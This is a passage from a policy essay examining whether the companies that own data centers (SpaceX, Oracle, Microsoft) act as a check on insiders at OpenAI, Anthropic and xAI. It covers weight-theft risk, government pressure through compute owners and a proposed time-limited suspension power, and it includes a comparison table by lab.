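The data center's owner also has insiders. A SpaceX administrator might try to copy Claude's weights from the machines that run it, and someone who controlled both Grok and a stolen copy of Claude would be more dangerous than someone who controlled only one of them. Confidential computing is one of the few measures that would help protect the lab from the owner while preserving most of the owner's check on the lab.

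A government could also pressure a lab through the company that owns its computers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard reports that in February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, then designated the company a supply chain risk. The department pressured Anthropic directly in that dispute, but SpaceX's military work also gives it influence over SpaceX, which it could use to force cooperation from a lab whose computers SpaceX owns.

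A narrower power would reduce these dangers. A contract could let the operator suspend particular machines for a few days, require it to give its reasons to someone outside both companies' management, and end the suspension automatically unless that person agreed to extend it. This would give the operator time to act on a genuine suspicion but limit how long it could harm a competitor. Anthropic's trust might receive those reports, though its trustees would need technical help to assess them. The labs' published contract terms include no such arrangement.

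### Where the argument holds

| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute has left the hyperscalers | Little has, if Oracle counts as one; more may from 2028 | About a quarter has, mostly to SpaceX | Almost all |
| The hyperscalers were a working check | Possible, with no sign of use | Possible, with no sign of use | Oracle had a brief and small role |
| The new operators are weaker | Not clearly at Abilene; undecided in Pike County and at Camellia | Not at Colossus; probably at Lake Mariner | Yes, for Grok |
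| Nobody else fills the gap | Partly true | Partly true, because of the trust | Largely true |

The argument fits xAI best, but xAI never had much of a check to lose, because it rented only a little capacity from Oracle early on and built nearly all of its present capacity itself. If it had rented its large cluster from Oracle, as the two companies had discussed, another company's staff might now be administering the machines that train Grok. Musk built in Memphis instead, and so avoided creating a check that xAI would have needed as it grew bigger and more capable.

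Anthropic's move has had mixed effects on the check on insiders. Renting from SpaceX may have strengthened it while creating a new danger of abuse, because SpaceX is at least as able as Amazon to stop a job and is less friendly to Anthropic. The leased sites probably weaken the check, but they are still a very small share of Anthropic's compute. This weakening will matter more as those sites grow, and sooner if Anthropic's insiders can already choose to run their work there.

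OpenAI has switched from Azure to Oracle but does not yet operate its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* still describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as relying mostly on rented cloud capacity in 2026. OpenAI would lose much more outside supervision by running its own cluster in Pike County than it did by switching to Oracle. It can still avoid that loss if, before the first machines arrive, it hires an outside operator that has its own duty to report misuse.
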